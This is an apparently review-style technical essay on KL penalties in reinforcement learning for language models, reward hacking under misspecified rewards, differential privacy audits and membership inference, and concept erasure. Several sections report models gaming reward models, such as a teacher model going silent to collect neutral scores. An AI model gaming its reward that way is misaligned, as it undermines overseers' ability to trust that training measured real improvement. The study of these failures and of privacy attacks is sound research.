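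K3 in the loss comes close to the correct rate in the table, but for a reason that has little to do with the intended penalty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had already shown that its gradient, for a single choice, is that of the reversed divergence D(π_ref‖π). This effect, which they call incidental, comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which averages to zero and is included only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by ten would leave the estimate unbiased but make the restraint ten times stronger.

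The two divergences are zero when the model matches the reference, but they lead to different models once there is a reward. Suppose half of the reference's responses earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.1. From the formulas that Tang and Munos give for the best policies, the unrewarded responses keep a total probability of about 0.005% under the intended penalty and almost 5% under the reversed one. For whole sequences, K3 in the loss matches the intended penalty even less closely, because it applies the reversed divergence to each next token separately and leaves out how one token affects the divergence later on.

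Tang and Munos note that a third estimator, K2 = ½(ln r)², gives a biased value but the right gradient for a single choice when placed in the loss. In the first example, it averages 0.161 instead of 0.144, but its rate is exactly right at 1.10. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes reporting the value from K3 and training on the gradient from K2.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. They tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.

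With K1 in the loss, the Llama model's training was unstable at three of the four values. When the Qwen model trained stably, it did about as well as with no penalty, as the theory predicts. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value. With K3 in the loss, as in the popular algorithm GRPO, the gradient is biased, but training was stable.

K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on every test. At a β of 0.05, the Qwen model's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. The Llama model's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science subjects. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the missing half of the gradient, and in a shorter run with the Qwen model this also did better than K3 in the loss.

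These results support using the correct gradient, but they don't show that it restrains a model better. Every test measured accuracy, and a smaller β gave higher accuracy in both stable configurations. K1 in the reward may have scored higher partly because it restrains less at the same β. Shah and colleagues found that the reversed divergence stayed lower with K3 in the loss, but they say this does not explain the difference in accuracy. On a third model, which they trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty worked best.

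The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from an older version of the model because waiting for the newest one would slow training. None of the four configurations has the right gradient in this setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still uses the biased gradient. It advises developers to put the penalty in the reward and to state which estimator they used and where they put it. Without that information, readers cannot tell from the value of β how strongly the penalty kept the model near its starting point, or whether it did so at all.

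### How much harm fits in a small divergence

With a corrected gradient, training would control the divergence that developers intended it to control, but this would not show whether a small divergence keeps a model safe.

Suppose the reference takes some harmful action once in a million responses. A new policy takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a formula for the divergence of such a policy. When the action is very rare under the reference, with probability q, and the new policy takes it a share α of the time, the divergence is close to

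α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

Here that is 0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The model now takes the harmful action 10,000 times as often, but its divergence from the reference is only 0.082 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the average reward by 0.0082, so the change raises the net reward if the scorer mistakenly rates the action more than about 0.82 above a typical response. Making the action rarer under the reference hardly helps, because the divergence would still be only 0.151 nats if the reference took it once in a billion responses.

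No policy within 0.082 nats of this reference can take the action more than about 1% of the time, and taking an action that the reference never takes would make the divergence infinite. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how harmful the action is, which the formula does not include. That rate would be trivial for clumsy phrasing but not for deleting a user's files.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

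Kwa and colleagues asked when a model can exploit this weakness to earn unlimited reward. They write the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. The answer depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

Suppose the chance that the reference produces a response with a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million and average 2,000. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward, and the divergence is again 0.082 nats. Rewards above a million are far rarer, but producing them once in 100,000 responses adds the same 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By going further into the tail, the model can reach any average reward with almost no divergence. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t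 is e^(−t), the same gain requires about 20 nats however far the model goes.

If the true value of responses is light-tailed, such a policy is about as good as the reference because its divergence is almost zero, so training has gained nothing. But if harms are heavy-tailed too, a policy can cause enormous average harm at almost no divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. This agrees with the benign cases of Goodhart's law that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe. But Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, since whatever makes a response bad may also mislead the scorer.

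Tests of two reward models for heavy tails mostly found light ones. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found no effective way to exploit the larger model. Using the best string 1% of the time would have moved the trained model 13.35 nats from the reference model, because the reference was so unlikely to write it, and would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence that those two models were safe from this failure. Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tailed case, but not the 0.82 error in the earlier example.

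### A reference that is only an imitation

People trust the reference model because it imitates human writing, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy close to an imitator is not necessarily close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that copies the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

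They argue that this problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator cannot predict with confidence what a person would do in an unprecedented situation, so it assigns some probability to many simple behaviours, including ones no person would choose. Reinforcement learning can then select whichever of these earns the most reward. Their theorem shows that the divergence this requires stays small however much human data the imitator has seen, provided a new event occurs that is simple to describe. The theorem applies to an idealised predictor that no computer could run.

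Cohen and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model over a whole conversation of 256 tokens, which is stricter than the usual penalty. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat one.

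A limit of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, but the teacher used most of the 20 nats on its first few replies. After a few silences, the reference model also predicts more silence, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token. With a total of 10 nats, a model can always do what the reference would do once in 22,000 conversations. The experiment involved only a handful of training runs and a crude reward, so it shows that a tight limit can fail but not how often.

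Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. A 1% cap on total variation would let a model take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the reference never took it. They propose changing the reference to one that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a model's divergence from the human would then be no larger than its divergence from this reference. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference at a practical scale.

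### Penalising where the model ends up

A KL penalty on a model's choices can also miss consequences that build up over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin pump whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

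They propose to compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of the states and actions that each policy actually visits. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1,

which reacts much more strongly when a rare event becomes common. For the policy that takes a one-in-a-million action 1% of the time, it is about 100, compared with 0.082 nats for KL.

This distance comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference visits. If training raises the measured reward by G standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

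(G − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 2.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.125. With χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25, and the true reward might have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee in general.

They tested the penalties in five settings. The figures are true rewards, with those for traffic and glucose in thousands.

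| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. For glucose, most of the further gain came from including the states visited in the penalty rather than from the choice of formula, since KL on states and actions scored −48.9 and χ² on actions alone scored −74.8. However, each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and developers who don't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

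The method also brings back the problem of estimation, because nobody can compute the occupancy divergence directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the two policies' visits and derive an estimate from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) built on this work in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and found that accurate estimation was pivotal. They consider the original method's worst-case protection weak, and instead train a policy against the least favourable reward that has the assumed correlation, which gave better worst-case results in their tests. In states that the reference never visits, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad.

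A more basic difficulty is that good behaviour may also be far from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy is safe and earns a measured reward of 1, the intended policy earns 3 at a distance of 2, and a policy that exploits the reward earns 10 at a distance of 3. The intended policy beats the starting one only if the penalty is below 1 per unit of distance, and it beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 7, so no penalty strength makes the intended policy score highest.

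Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked for this problem in four small grid-based games. They tested each game with two distances between occupancy measures and two ways of turning learned values into a policy, for a total of sixteen combinations with ten training runs each. In nine combinations, no penalty strength put the intended policy first in any run. One of the games was a version of the tomato-watering gridworld in which Laidlaw and colleagues had their clear success. The two groups used different reference policies, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that the method depends heavily on a reference policy that already visits the right states.

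For a chatbot that writes a single response, occupancy and action distributions are equivalent, so penalising divergence in visited states adds nothing. The difference matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their environment responds to each action. Kwa and colleagues note that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL divergence over visited states.

### Whether the penalty helps in practice

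The chatbot row in the table is good evidence for the ordinary KL penalty. Training reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16 without the penalty, but raised it slightly to 16.81 with it. The "true" reward was the score from a larger reward model, but a fall of that size is hard to dismiss. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says that developers also use the penalty to steady training and keep the text fluent.

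Other experiments found little or no benefit from penalising divergence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model against a weaker judge and evaluated it with a stronger one. At all four penalty strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, the model exploited the weaker judge about as much as it did with no penalty. A 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that the penalty did not measurably improve the true score, although the true score did fall once divergence had grown large. Divergence can therefore help gauge how far a model has over-optimised its reward, even when penalising divergence achieves little.

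A penalty also pulls a model towards the reference's faults. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already making the model exploit the reward less. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because the penalty brought back the reference's mixture of good and bad answers. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would reach without it.

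The case for the KL penalty is weakest when a program can check the answer, and some recent training recipes for such tasks drop it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge. They suggest that errors in a reward often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the model's parameters changes the reward greatly. They therefore penalise the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from such peaks without tying the model to its starting point. This did better than a KL penalty across their experiments with language models. Their theory assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it does not rule out a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

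## Privacy loss and the audits that test it

A KL penalty limits an average, so a model can go from taking an action one time in a million to taking it 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats. *Differential privacy* limits the worst case instead. It applies to programs that take in people's data and release a partly random result, such as a noisy statistic or a trained model, and it requires that adding or removing one person's record not make any result much more or less likely. If that change raises a result's probability from one in a million to 1%, the privacy loss is ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

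Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the program. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 one person's record can change a probability by about 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000. δ is a small allowance for failures, often 10⁻⁵. In some versions of the definition, D′ lacks the person's record, and in others it has someone else's record in its place. The number of records is secret only in the first kind.

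A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on the privacy loss of an algorithm as written. The bound applies to a running program only if the program matches the algorithm. An *audit* attacks the running program and gives a lower bound on that program's privacy loss.

### Adding noise

The usual way to get a guarantee is to add random noise to a result. The amount depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that one person's record can change the result before noise is added. A count of patients with some disease has a sensitivity of 1. Suppose a hospital adds Laplace noise, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). If the true count is 41 instead of 40, the probability curve for the published count shifts by 1, and the probability of publishing any particular figure changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b to 1/ε therefore gives a privacy loss of ε. The published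 count is off by 1 on average at ε = 1, and by 10 at ε = 0.1.

Further calculations on a private result are equally private, provided they don't use the original data again. Losses from separate releases add up, so two releases with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most 2ε.

Developers train neural networks privately with DP-SGD, a modified form of the standard training algorithm. At each step, it draws a random batch and computes the gradient of the loss on each example. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which caps the sensitivity of their sum at C. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

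The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites older results on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the best accuracy was 60% at an ε of about 1 and over 99% without privacy protection. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8, which allows that factor of almost 3,000. Developers who accept such a large ε hope that the true privacy loss is much smaller than the proved one.

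### Turning an attack into a bound

*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. In a simple attack, the attacker guesses yes if the model's loss on the record is unusually low. An auditor tests a training program by planting a record, called a canary, in the training data for some runs and leaving it out of others. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker guesses yes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is that share among runs without it.

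The attacker's guess depends only on the released model, so the models that lead to a yes form one of the sets A in the definition. Applying the definition to that set gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ)/FPR].

If ε is 1, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can recognise the canary at most 0.27% of the time, ignoring δ. If an attack recognises it 5% of the time at that false positive rate, ε must be at least ln(0.05/0.001), or about 3.9, again ignoring δ. Applying the same argument to the guess "no" gives a second bound, which is useful when an attack can confidently rule out membership.

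These rates are estimates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) corrects for this by putting a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper one for the false positive rate into the formula. Suppose the 5% and 0.1% came from 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without, with a single false positive. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 3.7% and the false positive rate as high as 0.56%, so the auditor can certify an ε of only 1.9. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the certified ε would be 3.7.

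*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that outputs a lower bound on a program's ε at a stated confidence level. If the bound exceeds the claimed ε, the program violates its guarantee at that confidence level. A bound below the claim does not confirm the guarantee, because the confidence level limits false alarms, not missed violations. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a review of 45 papers, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers can be assured at some level of confidence that it holds. They do add that an audit would not be much use for finding bugs if it passed programs that leak twice the stated amount.

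An audit can also overstate the loss if the auditor does not control which records go into training. Suppose a model is trained on emails from before some date, and the auditor uses later emails as the records left out of training. An attacker can then separate the two groups by topic, even if the model has memorised nothing. Attacks on finished models, including those used to test unlearning, often lack this control. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares an audit that has it to a randomised controlled trial, which is expensive on an industrial system. The paper's method avoids intervening in training by auditing only the labels. It keeps each record, has another model supply a substitute label, and tests whether an attacker can tell the substitute from the real one. Poor substitutes would make the audit report too much leakage, so the paper's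 bounds allow for how far the substitutes differ from real labels.

### Programs that broke their guarantees

Attacking a program takes many runs, and a successful attack does not show where the error is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., 2026) presents an audit that inspects the program's internals, and its basic check takes only two runs.

In the first run, on dataset D, the audit records the input, the declared sensitivity, the noisy output and the state of the random number generator for every call to a routine that adds noise. In the second run, on dataset D′, it makes each routine return the output recorded in the first run, whatever the new input. The rest of the program receives the same values as before, so it should behave identically. If it takes a different branch or uses a different setting, private data have reached it without added noise. The audit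 also compares the inputs to each routine across the two runs, and if they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the routine adds too little noise.

In one demonstration, a function counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated for a sensitivity of 1. On datasets of three and four records, the inputs to the noise routine are 6 and 8. These differ by 2, so the privacy loss is twice the stated value.

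Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. The SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in a dataset but then computed covariances from the original data, so a single outlier could change the result by any amount. Diffprivlib's linear regression calculated part of its sensitivity from each feature's lower limit and ignored the upper one. For a feature ranging from 0 to 100, this gives a sensitivity of zero and therefore no noise. MOSTLY AI's engine could apply two noisy routines to the same column but count the privacy loss from only one, so it reported ε when the actual loss was 2ε.

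The auditors stopped checking each implementation once they found a bug, so there may be more. They found no violations in several libraries, including Google's and OpenDP. One error, in SmartNoise SQL, made the accountant overstate the privacy loss, which is the safe direction. Every alarm corresponds to a real fault in the code, but a clean result applies only to the pairs of datasets and the code branches tested. The audit would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The basic check also assumes that the noise routines work. When they might not, a slower version runs each routine many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss from the outputs.

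Sometimes the code is faithful and the formula is wrong. Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026), in *SnapAudit*, audited systems that put private examples into a language model's prompt. One system divides the examples into groups, asks the model for an answer with each group, adds Gaussian noise to the votes and releases the winner. It set the standard deviation of the noise by a classical formula,

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

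whose proof covers only values of ε below 1. At a claimed ε of 16, Xia and colleagues measured 17.34. An exact calculation for that amount of noise gives about 18.9, so the claim was false by more than the audit could detect. At a claimed 8 they measured 7.90 and found no violation.

Calling the language model is the expensive part of such an audit, but its answers hardly vary at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. Xia and colleagues therefore called it only 20,000 times and simulated the noise a million times.

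They found a mistake in the proof for a second system, which averages numerical representations of the model's responses. The designers had put the sensitivity at 1, but for T groups it is 2/T. The mistake is harmless with two or more groups, but with only one group the noise is half of what it should be. In that case, the measured loss on one dataset was 12.96, compared with a claimed ε of 8.

Xia and colleagues also planted a common programming error, passing the variance of the noise to a function that expects the standard deviation. At a claimed ε of 8, the program used 0.85² = 0.72 instead of the correct standard deviation of 0.85, and the measured loss was 9.6. If the correct value is above 1, the same error adds too much noise, so a developer who tested the code only at small values of ε, which need more noise, would miss the error.

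A proof may also leave out something the program does. DP-SGD programs usually divide the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size, while the standard proof covers the undivided sum. Dividing by a fixed public number would not affect the privacy guarantee, but many programs divide by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records. Adding a fifth record to a dataset of four then shrinks the noise in every model parameter by 20%, and an attacker who sees thousands of noisy parameters can easily measure the change.

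Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, audited single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five images. All four leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. Auditing a dataset of 60,000 images this way required too much computation, so they calculated the guarantee their own analysis could support. For three of the four methods, this guarantee was weaker than the stated one, so a violation is possible but not demonstrated.

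Cebere and colleagues had found the same kind of dependence in Opacus, Meta's library for private training. According to Wang and colleagues, that audit measured a privacy loss of about 2.5 on a small dataset, where the library's accountant calculated 1.2. The two figures agreed on large datasets. Cebere and colleagues note that if the guarantee is for replacing one record with another, the number of records is public and a program may use it freely. They recommend that libraries require developers to state which definition they are using.

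### When an audit finds much less than the proof allows

In audits of neural networks trained with DP-SGD, the measured loss is more often well below the proved bound. Modi and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 10 and audited it with several kinds of canary. The measured ε was 0.47 with a mislabelled image, 1.14 with an adversarial example, and 2.93 with a canary built along the direction in which the training images vary least. The training method and its guarantee were the same each time, so an audit that used only the mislabelled image would have measured about one sixth of the loss found with the last canary.

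Part of the shortfall is statistical. Each audit used 200 models trained with the canary and 200 without. Even if the attacker had guessed right every time, the corrected formula would give a lower bound on ε of only about 4.0 at 95% confidence, so these runs could not have confirmed a loss of 10. Auditors often avoid this limit by assuming that the attack's scores follow two Gaussian curves, measuring how far apart the curves are, and extrapolating. Modi and colleagues did this too, and acknowledge that the assumption can inflate the estimate and that the result is not always a valid bound. Annamalai and colleagues found a related fault in several published audits, which estimate a curve of error rates but report a confidence interval that is valid for only one point on it.

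The rest of the gap can come from a loose proof or a weak attack, depending on what the attacker can do. The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can choose the canary's gradient. Audits that give the attacker these powers have found privacy loss close to the proved bound, so the bound is nearly tight in that setting.

Some audits save compute by planting many canaries in a single training run and counting how many the attacker classifies correctly. When Annamalai and colleagues wrote their review, the best of these audits had measured an ε of only about 4.5 against a proved bound of 8. Audits that use more compute nearly reach the bound when the attacker has the same powers, so most of that gap must come from the single-run method.

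Most real attackers see only the finished model and can contribute at most an ordinary training example. The proof assumes a stronger attacker because researchers do not know how to prove a better bound in general for the weaker one, although Modi and colleagues cite theoretical cases in which hiding the intermediate models improves privacy significantly. Modi and colleagues also count one audit in this setting as nearly tight, but Annamalai and colleagues, two of whom carried out that audit, disagree and recognise a tight one only for simple logistic regression. For larger models, the true privacy loss could be anywhere between the measured figure and the proved one.

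Modi and colleagues propose making a lower audited loss a goal in itself. During training, their program scores each example, for instance by the size of its gradient, and after each pass through the data it drops the highest-scoring examples in each class. On CIFAR-10, this had removed 10% of the training set by the end of training. They prove that dropping examples this way does not raise the upper bound, which stays at 10. For the three canaries above, the audited loss fell to between 0 and 0.07, and accuracy on new images fell by less than one percentage point.

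Canaries are unusual by design, so a filter that drops unusual examples will tend to catch them. Modi and colleagues accept that either the filtered training is more private than the theory predicts or auditors need better canaries. They have some evidence for the first explanation. Even canaries designed to evade the filter gave a lower privacy loss with it than without it. They also tried an attack that had broken HAMP, an earlier defence that hides how confident a model is. The attack uses only the model's predicted labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 28.5% of the planted records under HAMP but 0.95% under the filter.

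Still, a developer who tunes training until a fixed set of attacks fails may only widen the gap between the measured privacy loss and the true one, as happened with defences against adversarial images. The filter also removes unusual people's data from training. Modi and colleagues report that this does little harm to minority groups if the groups are large enough or the filter drops few examples.

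### The average person and the most exposed one

Differential privacy protects every person in the data, including the one whose record is easiest to recognise. Most membership inference evaluations instead run an attack on thousands of ordinary records and report its average success.

An attack can have an average accuracy close to chance and still completely breach some people's privacy. Suppose a model's training data include 10,000 people, and an attacker can identify 10 of them with certainty but knows nothing about the rest. If the attacker guesses that only those 10 were in the data, the true positive rate is 0.1% and the true negative rate is 100%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50.05%, almost the same as the 50% expected from coin flipping.

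*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) gives an extreme example of this, a defence that exposes one particular person and nobody else. Its average privacy looks better when it is evaluated on more people, even though that person still has none. The effect also occurs in ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack recognised training images 4% of the time on average, but recognised the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, those rates imply an ε of at least 3.7 and 6.9 respectively.

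The AUROC, or AUC, has a similar weakness because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones so high that an attacker could not rely on a positive result. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes GradNorm, an attack that looks competitive by this measure but fails at low false positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, to find out whether an attacker can confidently expose even a few people. The choice of score also affects which attacks researchers build. According to *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021), attacks designed for higher average accuracy still failed to capture the risk to the worst-case records.

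Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate helps, but the 4% above was measured that way and was still an average over images. If a guarantee holds, the inequality between the two rates holds for each person and therefore for the averages, so averages that break it prove a violation. Some people's own rates may still break the inequality when the averages satisfy it.

A person's risk also depends on who else is in the data. A patient with a rare disease may stand out in one hospital's records but not in another's. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) argues that the usual evaluations are flawed because they average a record's risk over many possible datasets, while a developer releases a model trained on just one. It kept the dataset fixed, varied only the network's random starting weights, and found that the usual method had wrongly classified a substantial number of records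 as low-risk.

Measuring each person's risk reliably at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes many thousands of models, because 1,000 models trained without that person's record produce only one false positive on average. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) concludes that searching for the most vulnerable record this way is computationally infeasible. It suggests computing an AUC for each record instead, which is probably more stable but may miss leaks that rarely occur. If training exposed someone completely in 1% of runs and revealed nothing in the others, that person's AUC would be 0.505, where 0.5 means no leak.

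## Whether deleted data and concepts are gone

A person whose record was used to train a model may later ask the developer to remove it. *Unlearning* is meant to produce a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained without the deleted data. Developers may also want to remove an attribute, such as gender, from the internal representations that a model passes to other programs. *Concept erasure* is meant to produce a representation that carries no information about the attribute, so that the mutual information between the two is zero.

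### Erasing a concept

Researchers usually look for a concept by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the representation. If the probe does no better than guessing, they conclude the concept is gone. Nobody can try every possible classifier, so researchers usually test only linear ones, which multiply each coordinate by a weight and add up the results. A representation *linearly guards* a concept if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as log loss or squared error.

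*LEACE* (2023) proves that a representation guards an attribute in this sense exactly when every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any linear predictor, some constant guess then does at least as well. With a convex loss, replacing a predictor's outputs within each group by their average cannot raise the loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the output at the group's mean, so it is the same for every group when the means are equal.

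The method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the representation as little as possible. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute this comes to

r(x) = x − s × [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the representation, and s lists the covariance of each coordinate with the attribute. Suppose there are two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first correlates with the attribute. Setting the first coordinate to zero would guard the attribute, at a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces it with 0.5x₂, the best linear guess from the second coordinate, at a mean squared change of 0.75.

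A less precise erasure method can damage a model much more than necessary. In the LEACE paper, the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text when LEACE removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer. An older method with the same linear guarantee raised the loss to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Anyone who had used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

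### What linear probes miss

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let the attribute Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The points with Z = 0 are (0,0) and (1,1), and those with Z = 1 are (0,1) and (1,0). Both pairs have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the representation already guards Z against linear probes, and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Any linear probe that minimises log loss gives every point a 50% probability of having Z = 1. Yet the two coordinates together determine Z, and a network with a single small hidden layer can compute Z from them.

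The guarantee also covers only convex losses, and the share of wrong answers is not one, so the linear rule "answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5" can still get three of the four points right. A linear classifier trained for some other purpose can also reveal the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class linear classifier cannot leak an erased concept, but the predictions of a classifier with more classes can reveal it completely. In the example, a three-class linear classifier can predict whether x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1 or 2, and anyone who sees it predict 1 knows that Z is 1.

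One response is to change the target. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to a class V of predictors:

I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

Here H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Z|X) is the lowest that any can reach with X. Usable information is the difference between the two. If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the exclusive-or example has 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate raises this to 1 bit, because Z = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Like sliced mutual information, usable information can rise when someone processes the data. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing may make existing information easier to use. Processing can also make information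 harder to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which leaves information present but unusable to a given reader.

Usable information is the right target when the developer knows what will read the representation. If the only reader is a linear classifier with a yes-or-no output, linear guardedness may be all that matters. Linear guardedness is harder to justify when the reader is the rest of a deep network. *LEACE* defends it by citing evidence that networks encode many features linearly, but leaves open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. Against an attacker, V should contain every predictor the attacker could compute, and nobody can search such a class for the best one, so a failed probe gives only a lower bound on what the attacker could learn. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a representation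 against nonlinear attackers in general is intractable without damaging it, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Attributes that go with the task

Even a method that erases perfectly can have the wrong target. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A chest tube in the image reveals past treatment, which the hospital may want to hide. In the study's 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

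Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over the rest. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. To still separate the diagnoses by 1, the score must average 0.77 lower for images with a tube than for other images with the same diagnosis. Someone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to detect the tube. More generally, a proof by He and colleagues shows that when the task and the attribute are associated, no representation with a linear signal for the task can guard the attribute both overall and within each diagnosis.

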